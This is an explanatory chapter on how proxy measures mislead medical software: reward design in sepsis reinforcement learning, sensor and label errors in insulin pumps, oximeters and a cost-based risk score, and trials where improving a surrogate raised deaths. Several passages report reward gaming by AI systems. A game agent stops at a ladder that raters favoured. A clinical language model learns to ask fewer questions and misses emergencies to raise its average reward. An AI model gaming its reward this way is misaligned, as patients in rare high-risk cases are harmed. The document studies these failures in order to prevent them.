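The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the total that a patient in state s can expect after treatment a, if every later choice is the best available. Each value depends on the values one step later:

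Q(s, a) = r + γ × average of [max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the treatments a′ available in s′. The average is over all possible next states, weighted by how likely each is.

Suppose a patient can move to only two states, a better one worth 60 points and a worse one worth −40. On a low dose, 80% of similar patients reached the better state, and on a high dose 60% did. Neither dose brings an immediate reward. With γ at 0.99, the low dose is worth 0.99 × (0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 40) = 39.6 points and the high dose 0.99 × (0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 40) = 19.8, so the policy for this state is the low dose. The 60 and the −40 come from applying the same equation to later states, up to the end of the stay, when the reward depends on whether the patient survived. The software starts with rough guesses and recalculates all the values until they barely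 change.

The equation also passes errors back to earlier decisions. If doctors gave the high dose to patients who were sicker in ways the state does not record, the 60% partly reflects their illness, and this confounding affects the value calculated for every earlier decision.

Rare treatments cause a related problem. *Towards Effective Patient Simulators* (Liventsev, Härmä and Petković, 2021) describes GYMIC, a sepsis simulator that other researchers built from hospital records. Some treatments occurred only a few times in the data and always ended well, so in the simulator they guaranteed recovery. A search for the highest-value treatment will tend to pick such flukes. Komorowski and colleagues therefore limited the AI Clinician to decisions that doctors made fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended dose more than 5% of the time, which is not especially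 rare with 25 options. In the other 237 states, the recommendation rests on a smaller share of cases.

### Rewards before the outcome

Patient records in the AI Clinician's data averaged about 14 steps, or 58 hours, so a survivor's record contains about 14 dosing decisions but only one reward. Some doses may have helped and others may have harmed the patient, but they all share the same result. Researchers call the difficulty of telling them apart the credit assignment problem. With 25 options at each step, there are about 4 × 10¹⁹ possible sequences of 14 doses, so no set of records can cover more than a tiny fraction of them. Grouping patients into shared states makes the problem manageable but does not remove it.

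Designers can make learning easier by adding rewards along the way. In sepsis they often use the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores six organ systems from 0 to 4 each, so that 24 is the worst possible total. They also use lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. Liventsev and colleagues give GYMIC's formula for these rewards, which in simpler notation is:

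r = C₀ × [SOFA unchanged and above 0] + C₁ × (change in SOFA) + C₂ × tanh(change in lactate)

The square bracket equals 1 when the condition is true and 0 otherwise. The three constants must be negative so that the reward falls when the patient gets worse or fails to improve. The tanh function only gives values between −1 and 1, which stops one extreme blood test from outweighing the rest of the reward.

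For example, suppose C₀ = −0.1, C₁ = −0.5 and C₂ = −1. If SOFA falls from 9 to 7 and lactate falls by 1 mmol/L, the reward for that step is 1 + 0.76 = 1.76 points. If SOFA stays at 9 and lactate rises by 1 mmol/L, the penalty is 0.1 + 0.76 = 0.86 points. This gives the software feedback at every step, and GYMIC still adds a large reward for survival or a large penalty for death at the end.

Komorowski and colleagues decided against intermediate rewards of this kind. They cite trials in which treatments improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygenation but worsened survival, and they note that experienced doctors often warn junior colleagues against "making the numbers look good". Drudi, Mollura and Barbieri, in *Analysis of Reward Formulation Based on Mean Arterial Pressure in Reinforcement Learning*, set out to show that a blood pressure reward is viable. Using 20,496 intensive care stays,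 they compared a reward based only on 90-day mortality with one that also included blood pressure. Survival is the right thing to reward if the data can support it. Adding blood pressure gives a stronger signal, but the designer then has to decide how much a change in blood pressure should count relative to a death.

### Vasopressin timing in the OVISS study

Norepinephrine is the usual first vasopressor in septic shock. Doctors may add a second, vasopressin, but they disagree about when. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy on the records of 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals. The policy's only choice, made every hour for up to 120 hours, is whether to start vasopressin.

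The state combines fixed characteristics, such as age and weight, with 14 variables that the researchers updated hourly. These include blood pressure, lactate, SOFA score, norepinephrine dose, urine output, and whether the patient is on a ventilator. If a measurement was missing, the researchers carried the last value forward. Shorter time steps capture faster changes but leave more gaps to fill. Wu and colleagues found that one- and two-hour steps had so many missing values that their model could overfit, or learn quirks of the data that do not apply to new patients.

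The discount factor was 0.99. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review by intensive care doctors, lists the rewards from the study's supplement:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Death, counted in the final hour | −20 |
| Each hour survived | +1 |
| Lactate falls over the next six hours | +1 |
| Blood pressure rises from below 65 mmHg to 65 or more over the next four hours | +1 |
| SOFA falls over the next six hours | +3 |
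| Norepinephrine dose falls over the next four hours | +1 |

Murray and colleagues object that small rewards, repeated every hour, can outweigh the penalty for death. For example, with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, 24 hourly rewards of +1 add up to (1 − 0.99²⁴) ÷ 0.01, or about 21.4 points. If the patient dies at the next step, a 20-point penalty subtracts 20 × 0.99²⁴, or about 15.7, so the total is still about +5.7 even though the patient died after a day.

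This sum fits the actual design. Each step lasts one hour, so a day has 24 steps, and every living patient earns the +1 for survival even if norepinephrine does not fall. Other improvements add to the total. The penalty for death would have to be more than 27 to cancel a day of these points.

A patient's record also ends when the patient recovers from shock or leaves intensive care, and the hourly points stop then. The Bottom Line notes that a patient who moves to an ordinary ward after 24 hours has the same score as one who dies after 44. This is true without discounting, but with γ at 0.99 the patient who dies scores slightly higher, with 22.9 points against 21.4. A patient who spends the full 120 hours in shock and survives gets about 70. The hourly point therefore favours a slow recovery over a quick one, although the points for falling SOFA and lactate favour a quick one.

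The four- and six-hour windows also distort the rewards. The Bottom Line points out that the value equation already accounts for future hours, so rewards that also cover future hours count some improvements twice. As the review describes them, the windows also overlap, so a single lasting fall in SOFA would earn 3 points in each of the six hours before it. The total of 18 points is almost as large as the penalty for death.

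Vasopressin raises blood pressure, which lets doctors reduce norepinephrine. According to Murray and colleagues, randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs found lower requirements for drugs like norepinephrine, but only low-certainty evidence of fewer deaths (relative risk 0.95, 95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04). Starting vasopressin may therefore earn the policy some of the points whether or not it helps the patient survive. This could be one reason why the learned policy recommended it for 87% of patients in three other databases, whereas doctors had given it to 31%.

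Kalimouttou and colleagues tested how much their findings depended on these choices. Patients whose treatment matched the policy had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81), though this estimate comes from records rather than a trial. With γ at 0.95, the odds ratio was 0.91, and its confidence interval, 0.79 to 1.11, included 1, which means no effect. With two-hour steps, or with equal weights for the reward terms, the results were no longer statistically significant. If the policy reflected a strong effect of timing on survival, the results should have been less sensitive to such changes.

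The researchers' best reply is that the policy also had a higher estimated score than doctors on each part of the reward separately, including deaths alone. Blood pressure and lactate therefore do not account for the whole result.

Murray and colleagues propose two more tests. The first uses a lower discount factor, between 0.5 and 0.7, because they think even the study's lowest value, 0.90, favours the long term. This criticism seems too strong, since with hourly steps a reward one day away keeps only 8% of its value at 0.90. The second test, which is more useful, uses a reward in which the intermediate points can never exceed the penalty for death. The equal-weights analysis did not set this limit, and Murray and colleagues think it made death count for even less.

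A randomised trial will provide better evidence on when to start vasopressin. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* describes a comparison between starting it when other vasopressors reach the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute and waiting until they reach 0.4. The OVISS policy typically recommended starting at 0.20, and doctors typically started at 0.37. However, the trial tests fixed thresholds rather than the learned policy.

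### Rewarding a means as if it were the end

Doctors want norepinephrine to fall because that usually means the patient is recovering. The fall is a means to survival, or a sign of it, and has little worth of its own. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse what happens when a reward function mixes the two. They write r for the true reward and V for the value of a state, which includes the rewards it is likely to lead to. Apart from scaling, the faulty reward is:

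r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

β measures how far the designer mistakes means for ends. A small β might seem to do little harm, or even to help by guiding the software toward the right goal.

Their counterexample has three states. The first is an ordinary state with no reward, where the system spends most of its time. The second is a stepping stone, where the system loses 1 point per step and can stay indefinitely. The third is the goal, which gives a large reward and then returns the system to the ordinary state.

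Suppose that the goal is worth 100 points and that a full cycle takes 100 steps, 98 of them in the ordinary state. Each cycle earns 99 points, an average of 0.99 per step. Now suppose a designer gives the stepping stone 5 points because it leads to the goal. Under the designer's formula, going round the cycle earns 1.05 points per step and staying on the stepping stone earns 5. The software therefore stays on the stepping stone forever, and the true result is −1 per step, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example any fixed β above zero has the same effect once the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit.

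The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describe a program that researchers trained to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which players have to climb a ladder to reach a key. The researchers fitted the program's reward function to people's choices between short clips of play, and people preferred clips that showed progress towards the key. The program climbed to the top of the ladder and stopped there.

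The error is serious when the system can only rarely reach the true goal but can easily return to a state that is useful as a means and worth little in itself. Intensive care partly fits, since a patient survives a stay only once but SOFA and norepinephrine can fall many times. Whether repeated falls earn extra points depends on the formula. In GYMIC's formula, a rise in SOFA cancels an earlier fall of the same size, apart from discounting. According to The Bottom Line's list of terms, OVISS awards points for a fall and deducts none for a rise, so a patient who keeps relapsing and improving can score more than one who improves steadily.

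The theorem shows that giving a proxy a small weight does not guarantee that the proxy will do little harm. It does not prove that OVISS learned a bad policy, because it covers one artificial example that runs forever, whereas a hospital stay ends and the OVISS policy can only start one drug.

### Policies for warfarin and insulin

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but too much of it causes bleeding. Doctors adjust the dose to keep the international normalised ratio (INR), a measure of how slowly the blood clots, within a range. *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy* (Fülöp, Tóth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 14 studies of dosing software, three of which used reinforcement learning. In one of these, by Zeng and colleagues, 80.8% of patients had an excellent response by the study's INR criteria under the learned policy, compared with 41.6% under doctors. The estimated time to reach the target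 range was also shorter under the policy, at 3.8 days compared with 4.7.

Another of the three, by Petch and colleagues, also examined clinical outcomes. Among 28,232 patients, time in range was higher where doctors' doses agreed more often with the algorithm. Each 10% increase in agreement was associated with an 11% lower rate of a combined clinical outcome (hazard ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.00). This is encouraging for INR as a proxy, although patients whose doses are easy to predict may also be less likely to bleed or clot. Only three of the 14 studies in the review reported safety outcomes, and none was large enough to detect a difference in major bleeding.

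RL-DITR, a 2023 system, sets insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. It learns from a computer model of the patient, with rewards based on glucose. In a trial with 16 patients, average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (about 200 to 155 mg/dL), and nobody had severe hypoglycaemia. The trial had no comparison group, and glucose often improves in hospital anyway. Glucose responds to insulin within hours, so its changes are much easier to trace to particular doses than survival would be. However, the trial measured only the proxy that the software had learned to improve.

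### Language models that ask questions first

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models for clinical work, and here a reward based only on the final decision can cause trouble. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, reported experiments with MedGemma, a small medical language model. The model had to ask a simulated patient for findings, one at a time, and then choose an action. One task was to decide how urgently to treat chest or abdominal pain. The reward was:

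R = U − 0.03 × number of questions

U measures how well the final action suits the patient's true condition, which the model cannot observe. Because the researchers knew the simulator's exact rules, they could also calculate the ideal sequence of questions for every case.

Across three training runs, the average reward in the diagnostic task rose from 0.251 to 0.285, but the reward in high-risk cases fell from 0.160 to 0.098. The average number of questions also fell, from 2.5 to 1.8, although the ideal was about 3.9. In one emergency, the ideal procedure was to ask four questions and start emergency treatment, for a reward of 0.83. The trained model most often asked one question and admitted the patient without emergency treatment, for 0.17.

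Rare emergencies have little effect on the average reward. In that case, the wrong action lost 0.75 points, not counting deductions for questions. If 2 in 60 cases are emergencies, as in the test set, losing 0.75 points in each lowers the average reward by 0.025 points per case. Asking one extra question in every case lowers it by 0.03. A model can therefore raise its average reward by skipping a question needed only for emergencies, even if it then misses them.

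Murphy and Saenz first trained a model on examples of careful questioning, then applied reinforcement learning. The average reward rose from 0.318 to 0.431, but in high-risk cases it fell from 0.195 to 0.032, and the number of questions dropped from 2.8 to 1.3. The test set had only two high-risk cases, so the size of the decline is very uncertain. A second task, reviewing requests for repeat prescriptions, showed the same pattern with seven high-risk cases.

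The researchers then added an intermediate reward for each question, proportional to how much the answer reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. In the diagnostic task, this raised the average reward to 0.313 and brought the high-risk figure back to 0.157, about where it had started, but the model still asked only 2.1 questions.

The right weight for this extra reward was hard to find. In a third task, choosing the intensity of treatment with a blood thinner, the ideal was about three questions. The model asked 1.2 questions with a weight of 0.03, 2.7 with 0.1, and 4.1 with 0.2. At the highest weight it collected more information than the decision needed, and the average result got worse. These were single training runs on artificial patients, with scores that the researchers chose, so the best weight for a real clinic could be quite different.

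## When the measurement or the label is wrong

Controllers and learned policies both depend on the data they receive, which can be wrong in two ways. A sensor can misread a proxy measure, for example by showing a glucose level of 160 mg/dL when the true level is 100. The label, which is the recorded quantity that software learns to predict, can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing, as when hospital bills are used to measure how ill patients are. More accurate measurement would fix only the first problem, because a correct bill still doesn't measure illness.

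### From a sensor error to a dose

If a sensor reads 60 mg/dL too high and each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, the standard dose formula adds 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5 units. The extra insulin lowers glucose by 60 mg/dL, the size of the error.

Suppose a person's true glucose is 180 mg/dL and the target is 120. If the sensor reads correctly, the system gives 1.5 units of insulin and glucose falls to 120. If the sensor shows 240, the system gives 3 units and glucose falls to 60, which is hypoglycaemia. If the sensor shows 120, the system gives no insulin and glucose stays at 180.

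Feedback does not correct a constant sensor error, because a closed-loop pump compares the target with the sensor reading rather than the actual blood level. If the sensor reads 60 too high and the reading settles at 120, the patient's actual level is 60. Random errors do less harm because they partly cancel over many small doses.

Too little insulin takes longer to do harm than too much, but it can cause diabetic ketoacidosis, in which the body burns fat and acids build up in the blood. Pumps deliver only fast-acting insulin, so if a pump stops, its wearer has almost no insulin left after a few hours.

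Software can also misjudge glucose when the sensor works properly. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes a defect in a Tandem Diabetes Care pump. When the sensor temporarily lost its connection, the software estimated the glucose trend across the gap. If glucose was above 255 mg/dL at either end of the gap, the estimate was wrong, and the pump could deliver too much or too little insulin. The record lists only 63 pumps, and Tandem told their owners to turn off automatic dosing immediately.

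A pump also has to detect whether its own insulin is flowing. Some of Tandem's Mobi pumps falsely detect blockages and stop delivering insulin, even if the glucose readings are accurate, until the wearer acknowledges the alarm and restarts treatment. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports that Tandem had linked 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths to this fault by October 28, 2026.

### The FreeStyle Libre 3 recalls

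Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose sensors have given readings that were too high and readings that were too low. In 2024 Abbott recalled certain lots that could read too high. Epocrates' *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled due to risk of incorrect high glucose* (2024) reports two injuries and no deaths.

The larger problem was sensors that read too low. On November 24, 2025, Abbott announced a correction covering about 3 million Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors in the United States, and traced the fault to one production line. The company had received 736 reports of severe adverse events worldwide, including 57 in the United States, and seven reports of deaths, all in other countries. The FDA later gave the recall its most serious classification. According to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths by January 7, 2026. In July,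 The Capitol Forum's *Maude Monthly* (2026) reported that Abbott had disclosed another death and that the problem was still growing.

According to the FDA notice, a falsely low reading can hurt people by leading them to eat carbohydrate they don't need, or to skip or delay insulin. A closed-loop pump that relies on such a sensor would cut the insulin without anyone deciding to. The published totals don't show how many of the injuries involved a controller, because they don't separate people on automated pumps from people who chose their own doses. The difference between two injuries and 860 also doesn't prove that low readings are more dangerous than high ones, since the recalls differed in how many sensors were faulty and how long people wore them.

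### What adverse-event reports can show

Most of these injury counts come from reports that manufacturers must send to the FDA, which also accepts reports from patients and clinicians. The agency publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE. The FDA's *TPLC*, a summary by device type, lists about 686,000 reports between 2021 and early 2026 for one category of automated insulin system. A report can carry several codes.

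| Code in the report | Reports | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| No clinical signs, symptoms or conditions | 511,096 | 75% |
| Hyperglycaemia (high glucose) | 94,350 | 14% |
| Hypoglycaemia | 35,292 | 5% |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 7,519 | 1% |
| Device broke | 137,687 | 20% |
| Power problem | 125,287 | 18% |
| Incorrect or imprecise readings | 29,116 | 4% |
| Software problem | 14,653 | 2% |

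The table is useful as a list of what can go wrong. It suggests that cracked cases and dead batteries are reported far more often than faulty algorithms, and that most reported faults did not make anyone noticeably ill. But software errors may be underreported, because a wearer can easily see a broken case but may never trace a strange dose to one. The category also omits the t:slim X2, which the FDA files under a different code.

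The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the reports to calculate how often events happen, track rates over time or compare devices. Many events go unreported, nobody has verified that the device caused each one, and the database does not record how many people use a device or how often. Reports fell from 154,932 in 2022 to 129,584 in 2024 and rose to 152,966 in 2025. Those changes could come from the devices, the number of users or reporting habits.

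In *Themes, Rates, and Risk of Adverse Events of the Artificial Pancreas*, Ferguson and Lin (2024) compared adverse event rates across three manufacturers. They found 97 reports for Medtronic's systems, three for Insulet's and one for Tandem's. They then estimated sales and assumed that people report one event in every 100, which gave rates of 2,771 events per 100,000 devices for Medtronic and 50 for Tandem. These rates are not credible, because the search missed nearly all the reports. The FDA's summary counts more than 366,000 reports from 2021 to 2023 in a category where every listed recall is Medtronic's.

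Trials have comparison groups, which reports lack, but few serious events occur in them. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* pooled six trials with 519 young participants and found eight cases of ketoacidosis, seven of them in the automated groups (rate ratio 2.24, 95% confidence interval 1.13 to 4.42). The interval for severe hypoglycaemia was 0.63 to 4.60, which is compatible with fewer events in the automated groups or with many more. The ketoacidosis result deserves attention because a pump can fail in ways that an injection can't, but one or two more cases in the comparison groups would change it substantially.

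Sensors appear to account for a much larger share of problems in cohorts that follow known patients than in the FDA's table. In *Hybrid closed-loop therapy in adults with type 1 diabetes in England*, 19 of the 36 adverse events were sensor failures, inaccurate readings or skin reactions, and eight were failures of the pump or its tubing. Skin reactions make up some of the 19, so fewer than 19 events were sensor failures or inaccurate readings.

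### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

The Libre 3 fault affected whoever happened to receive a bad sensor, but errors in pulse oximeters fall more heavily on patients with darker skin. These devices estimate the blood's oxygen saturation by shining red and infrared light through a finger and measuring how much the blood absorbs. Melanin, the pigment in skin, also absorbs and scatters light, as Infobae's *Oxímetro de pulso experimental preciso independientemente del tono de piel, según investigadores* (2026) explains, and readings tend to be too high in these patients.

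In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020), Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues compared oximeter readings of 92 to 96%, which look safe, with the oxygen saturation of arterial blood drawn at nearly the same time. In data from many American hospitals, the true saturation was below 88%, more than 4 percentage points lower than the reading, in 17.0% of tests on Black patients and 6.2% of tests on white patients. At the University of Michigan, the figures were 11.7% and 3.6%.

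Race is only a rough guide to skin colour. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) cites laboratory studies in which some oximeters were less accurate on dark skin, especially at low saturations. An expert panel that advised the agency in 2022 thought that other factors, including poor blood flow, explained part of the difference.

An automatic oxygen controller would change the patient's treatment because of this error. The INTELLiVENT-ASV ventilator mode has a preset saturation range of 92 to 96% for patients with normal lungs. If the oximeter reads 5 points too high, a reading of 93% means a true saturation of 88%, but the controller would not add oxygen because the reading is in range. At a reading of 98%, the true saturation is an acceptable 93%, but the controller would reduce the oxygen until the reading was back in range, which would leave the true saturation between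 87 and 91%. With the ARDS preset of 88 to 94%, it would be between 83 and 89%.

An oximeter that reads too high also misleads a nurse who adjusts oxygen by hand. But a nurse who leaves the patient at a reading of 98% unintentionally leaves a margin for the error, and a controller that works as designed removes that margin by bringing the reading down to its target. One remedy is to compare the oximeter with an arterial blood test and shift the target by the difference, as one ventilation protocol already does for carbon dioxide. Staff would have to repeat the test, because the error can change with saturation and blood flow.

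Engineers are also trying to fix the sensor. A team at Tufts University has built ChromaSense, a wrist device that measures skin tone and adjusts its light to match. Infobae reports that its readings came within 1.4 to 2.9% of those from standard oximeters. Agreement with standard oximeters is a poor test of a device meant to correct their bias. Comparing its readings with oxygen levels measured in arterial blood from people with dark skin would be more convincing.

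### The FDA's oximeter guidance

The FDA's current guidance dates from 2013. It asks manufacturers to include at least two volunteers with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that is more, and judges accuracy by the root mean square error:

A = √[Σ (reading − true saturation)² ÷ n]

Here n is the number of paired measurements. For ordinary finger sensors, A should be no more than 3 percentage points. Suppose a manufacturer takes the same number of measurements from each of ten volunteers. The oximeter is off by 1.5 points in eight of them and reads 4 points too high in the two with dark skin. Then A = √[(8 × 1.5² + 2 × 4²) ÷ 10], or about 2.2, so the device passes.

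Many manufacturers may not have done even this much. Sleep Review, a trade magazine, describes a Johns Hopkins study that searched the FDA's clearance summaries for 17 terms about race, ethnicity or skin colour. Only 25% of summaries since 2016 contained any of them, up from 4.1% before the 2013 guidance. A summary can leave out a test the company ran, so the true share may be higher.

In January 2025 the FDA proposed replacement guidance for pulse oximeters. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the draft recommends that researchers test more participants and grade their skin both on the Monk scale, a chart of skin tones, and with objective methods. For oximeters already on sale, the FDA said it would generally review new labelling within 30 days if data showed comparable performance across skin tones. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*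 summarises a commentary by Lipnick, Ehie and colleagues, who welcomed the draft but warned that it could have unintended harmful effects without refinement. They noted that the problem was first reported nearly 40 years earlier.

The new guidance is still a draft, and even the final version will not bind manufacturers. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that the FDA has put finishing it on its second-tier list for the fiscal year ending in September 2027.

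Oximeter errors enter medical records, where other software can learn from them. Sleep clinics often count a pause in breathing only if oxygen falls by a set amount. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that oxygen-based scoring detected roughly 20% fewer of the events seen in airflow measurements in Black participants than in white participants. A program trained on the resulting severity scores could reproduce them perfectly and still underestimate the severity of sleep apnea in Black patients.

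### Cost as a label for need

A well-known example of a faulty label in medicine comes from commercial software that American hospitals and insurers used to find patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and easier appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined this software. It gave each patient a risk score based on insurance claims and did not use race.

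The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large teaching hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors decided whether to enrol others above the 55th percentile. Black patients had to be sicker to qualify automatically. At that cut-off, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had worse results on measures such as blood pressure and HbA1c than white patients with the same score.

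The software accurately predicted its label, which was the patient's medical cost over the following year. At any given score, Black and white patients had similar actual costs. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers attributed this to poorer access to care and to differences in how doctors treat Black patients and how much those patients trust them. As a measure of need, the score was therefore biased against Black patients, and checking its accuracy against the label would not have revealed this.

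To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which is not available to any software in advance. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained new models on the same kind of data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

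The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. With a label that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The test used only records, so it did not measure whether anyone's health improved. A count of chronic conditions reflects need much better than cost does, but it can miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor, because they have fewer diagnoses on file.

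In October 2019, New York's insurance and health authorities wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum makes the software, and told the company to stop using the program unless it could show that the results were free of racial bias. In the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), Obermeyer and several colleagues ask organisations to write down what each tool ought to predict, compare that with what it does predict, and check the gap for each group of patients.

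A 2024 federal rule banned health providers and insurers that receive federal money from discriminating through decision-support tools. From May 2025 it also required them to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The cost algorithm was racially biased but did not use race as an input, so a search for such tools would have missed it.

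## Why improving a proxy can fail to improve health

Even with accurate sensors and well-chosen labels, a treatment can improve the proxy without helping the patient, or can shorten the patient's life. The clearest evidence comes from drug trials, because some followed enough people for long enough to compare deaths. In these trials doctors, rather than software, adjusted the doses to reach a target for the proxy, much as a controller does.

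In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) describe the ideal case as a chain in which treatment changes the proxy and the proxy changes the outcome. If all of the treatment's effect passes along that chain, the proxy predicts what will happen to the patient. Real treatments often depart from this ideal. The proxy and the outcome may share a cause without either affecting the other, or the treatment may also affect the outcome in ways that bypass the proxy. The chain may also hold over only part of the proxy's range.

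### Suppressing a warning sign

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with frequent premature heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Doctors prescribed the drugs encainide and flecainide, which suppressed these beats, in the hope of preventing deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this practice. Its main comparison included only patients whose premature beats had fallen by at least 80% in an initial test of the drugs. After an average of ten months, 8.3% of patients on one of the two drugs had died (63 of 755), compared with 3.5% of those on placebo (26 of 743).

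A heart attack leaves a scar that can cause both premature beats and fatal rhythm disturbances. Suppressing the premature beats does not heal the scar, so the fatal disturbances can still occur. Buyse and colleagues note that a shared cause like this makes a proxy and an outcome correlate across patients even when treatment affects each separately.

A shared cause explains why the drugs did not help, but not why more people died. The drugs must also have caused harm. Most of the extra deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent. Both drugs slow electrical conduction in the heart, which can trigger a fatal rhythm in damaged muscle.

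### The same proxy in two kinds of diabetes

The ACCORD trial enrolled 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes, with an average age of 62, who had heart disease or a high risk of it. Doctors aimed for an HbA1c below 6.0% in half of them (the intensive group) and between 7.0% and 7.9% in the rest (the standard group). The two groups reached medians of 6.4% and 7.5%. After an average of 3.5 years, 257 people in the intensive group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group (hazard ratio 1.22, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46). The investigators stopped the intensive treatment early.

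The intensive group had fewer non-fatal heart attacks, so lower glucose may have helped in one way while the treatment did harm in others. Several things might explain the harm. About 10% of the intensive group needed medical help for hypoglycaemia, three times the share in the standard group, and 28% gained more than 10 kg, compared with 14%. Patients also took more drugs in more combinations. The investigators could not trace the extra deaths to any one of these. In a retrospective analysis, they found the extra deaths mainly among people whose HbA1c stayed above 7% despite intensive treatment. This suggests that the danger lay in continuing intensive treatment in patients who did not respond, rather than in low average glucose itself, but a retrospective comparison cannot prove it.

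Lowering glucose in type 1 diabetes had a much better result. In the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (DCCT), intensive treatment cut the risk of developing retinopathy by 76% in people who began without it, and slowed its progression by 54% in those who already had it. Severe hypoglycaemia was about three times as common with intensive treatment, but the patients were 27 on average and had healthier hearts. Over the long follow-up, those who had been treated intensively had fewer heart attacks and strokes.

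The two trials conflict less than they seem to. HbA1c averaged 7.4% in the DCCT's intensive group, almost the same as in ACCORD's standard group. ACCORD therefore tested a reduction beyond what the DCCT had achieved, in older and sicker people. In an ACCORD substudy, retinopathy progressed in 7.3% of the intensive group over four years, compared with 10.4% of the standard group. HbA1c was a good predictor of the treatment's effect on the retina but a poor one of its effect on survival, so it makes little sense to call a proxy valid without naming the outcome it is meant to predict.

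### Haemoglobin above its useful range

Among people with kidney disease, those with the lowest haemoglobin tend to die sooner, and doctors use epoetin and similar drugs to raise haemoglobin levels. The CHOIR trial assigned 1,432 patients to a haemoglobin target of 13.5 or 11.3 grams per decilitre (g/dL). In the higher-target group, 125 patients died, had a heart attack or stroke, or were hospitalised with heart failure, compared with 97 in the lower-target group (hazard ratio 1.34, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.74). Quality of life was no better with the higher target.

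TREAT was larger, with 4,038 patients who had diabetes, kidney disease and anaemia. Half received darbepoetin, a longer-acting relative of epoetin, with a haemoglobin target of 13 g/dL. The others received a placebo, and were given darbepoetin only if their haemoglobin fell below 9 g/dL. The darbepoetin group had 101 strokes and the placebo group had 53. The combined rate of deaths and cardiovascular events barely differed between the groups. Patients on darbepoetin needed fewer blood transfusions and reported slightly less fatigue.

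The usual interpretation is that correcting severe anaemia helps, while raising haemoglobin towards normal adds risk without much further benefit. Neither trial can separate the effect of haemoglobin from that of epoetin, because patients with the higher target also received much larger doses. A later analysis of CHOIR linked high doses to the worse outcomes. But sicker patients tend to respond less to the drug and so receive more of it, which would produce the same pattern even if high doses were harmless.

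### Prentice's criteria and the surrogate paradox

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a test for whether a surrogate can replace the true endpoint. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events in trials* sets out the four criteria, with Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true endpoint:

1. The treatment affects T.
2. The treatment affects S.
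3. T depends on S.
4. Once S is known, T no longer depends on Z.

The last criterion is the demanding one. *Informed decision‐making* gives Prentice's formula for it, where λ is the rate at which the true endpoint occurs at time t:

λ(t; S, Z) = λ(t; S)

Two patients with the same surrogate value must have the same risk, whether or not they received the treatment.

A drug can improve a proxy and still increase deaths. Suppose that a good proxy value lowers a patient's risk of death by 10 percentage points, and that a drug doubles the number of patients with a good value but is toxic and adds 6 percentage points to everyone's risk. At most half of all patients can gain a good value this way, so the drug's average benefit is at most 5 percentage points, which is less than the harm from its toxicity.

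| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good proxy | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Risk of death with a good proxy | 10% | 16% |
| Risk of death with a bad proxy | 20% | 26% |
| Deaths per 100 patients | 16 | 18 |

The drug improves the proxy, and a better proxy reduces deaths in both columns, yet the drug causes two more deaths per hundred people. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Checking the fourth criterion reveals the problem, because the proxy fails it: patients with the same proxy value have different risks of death with and without the drug.

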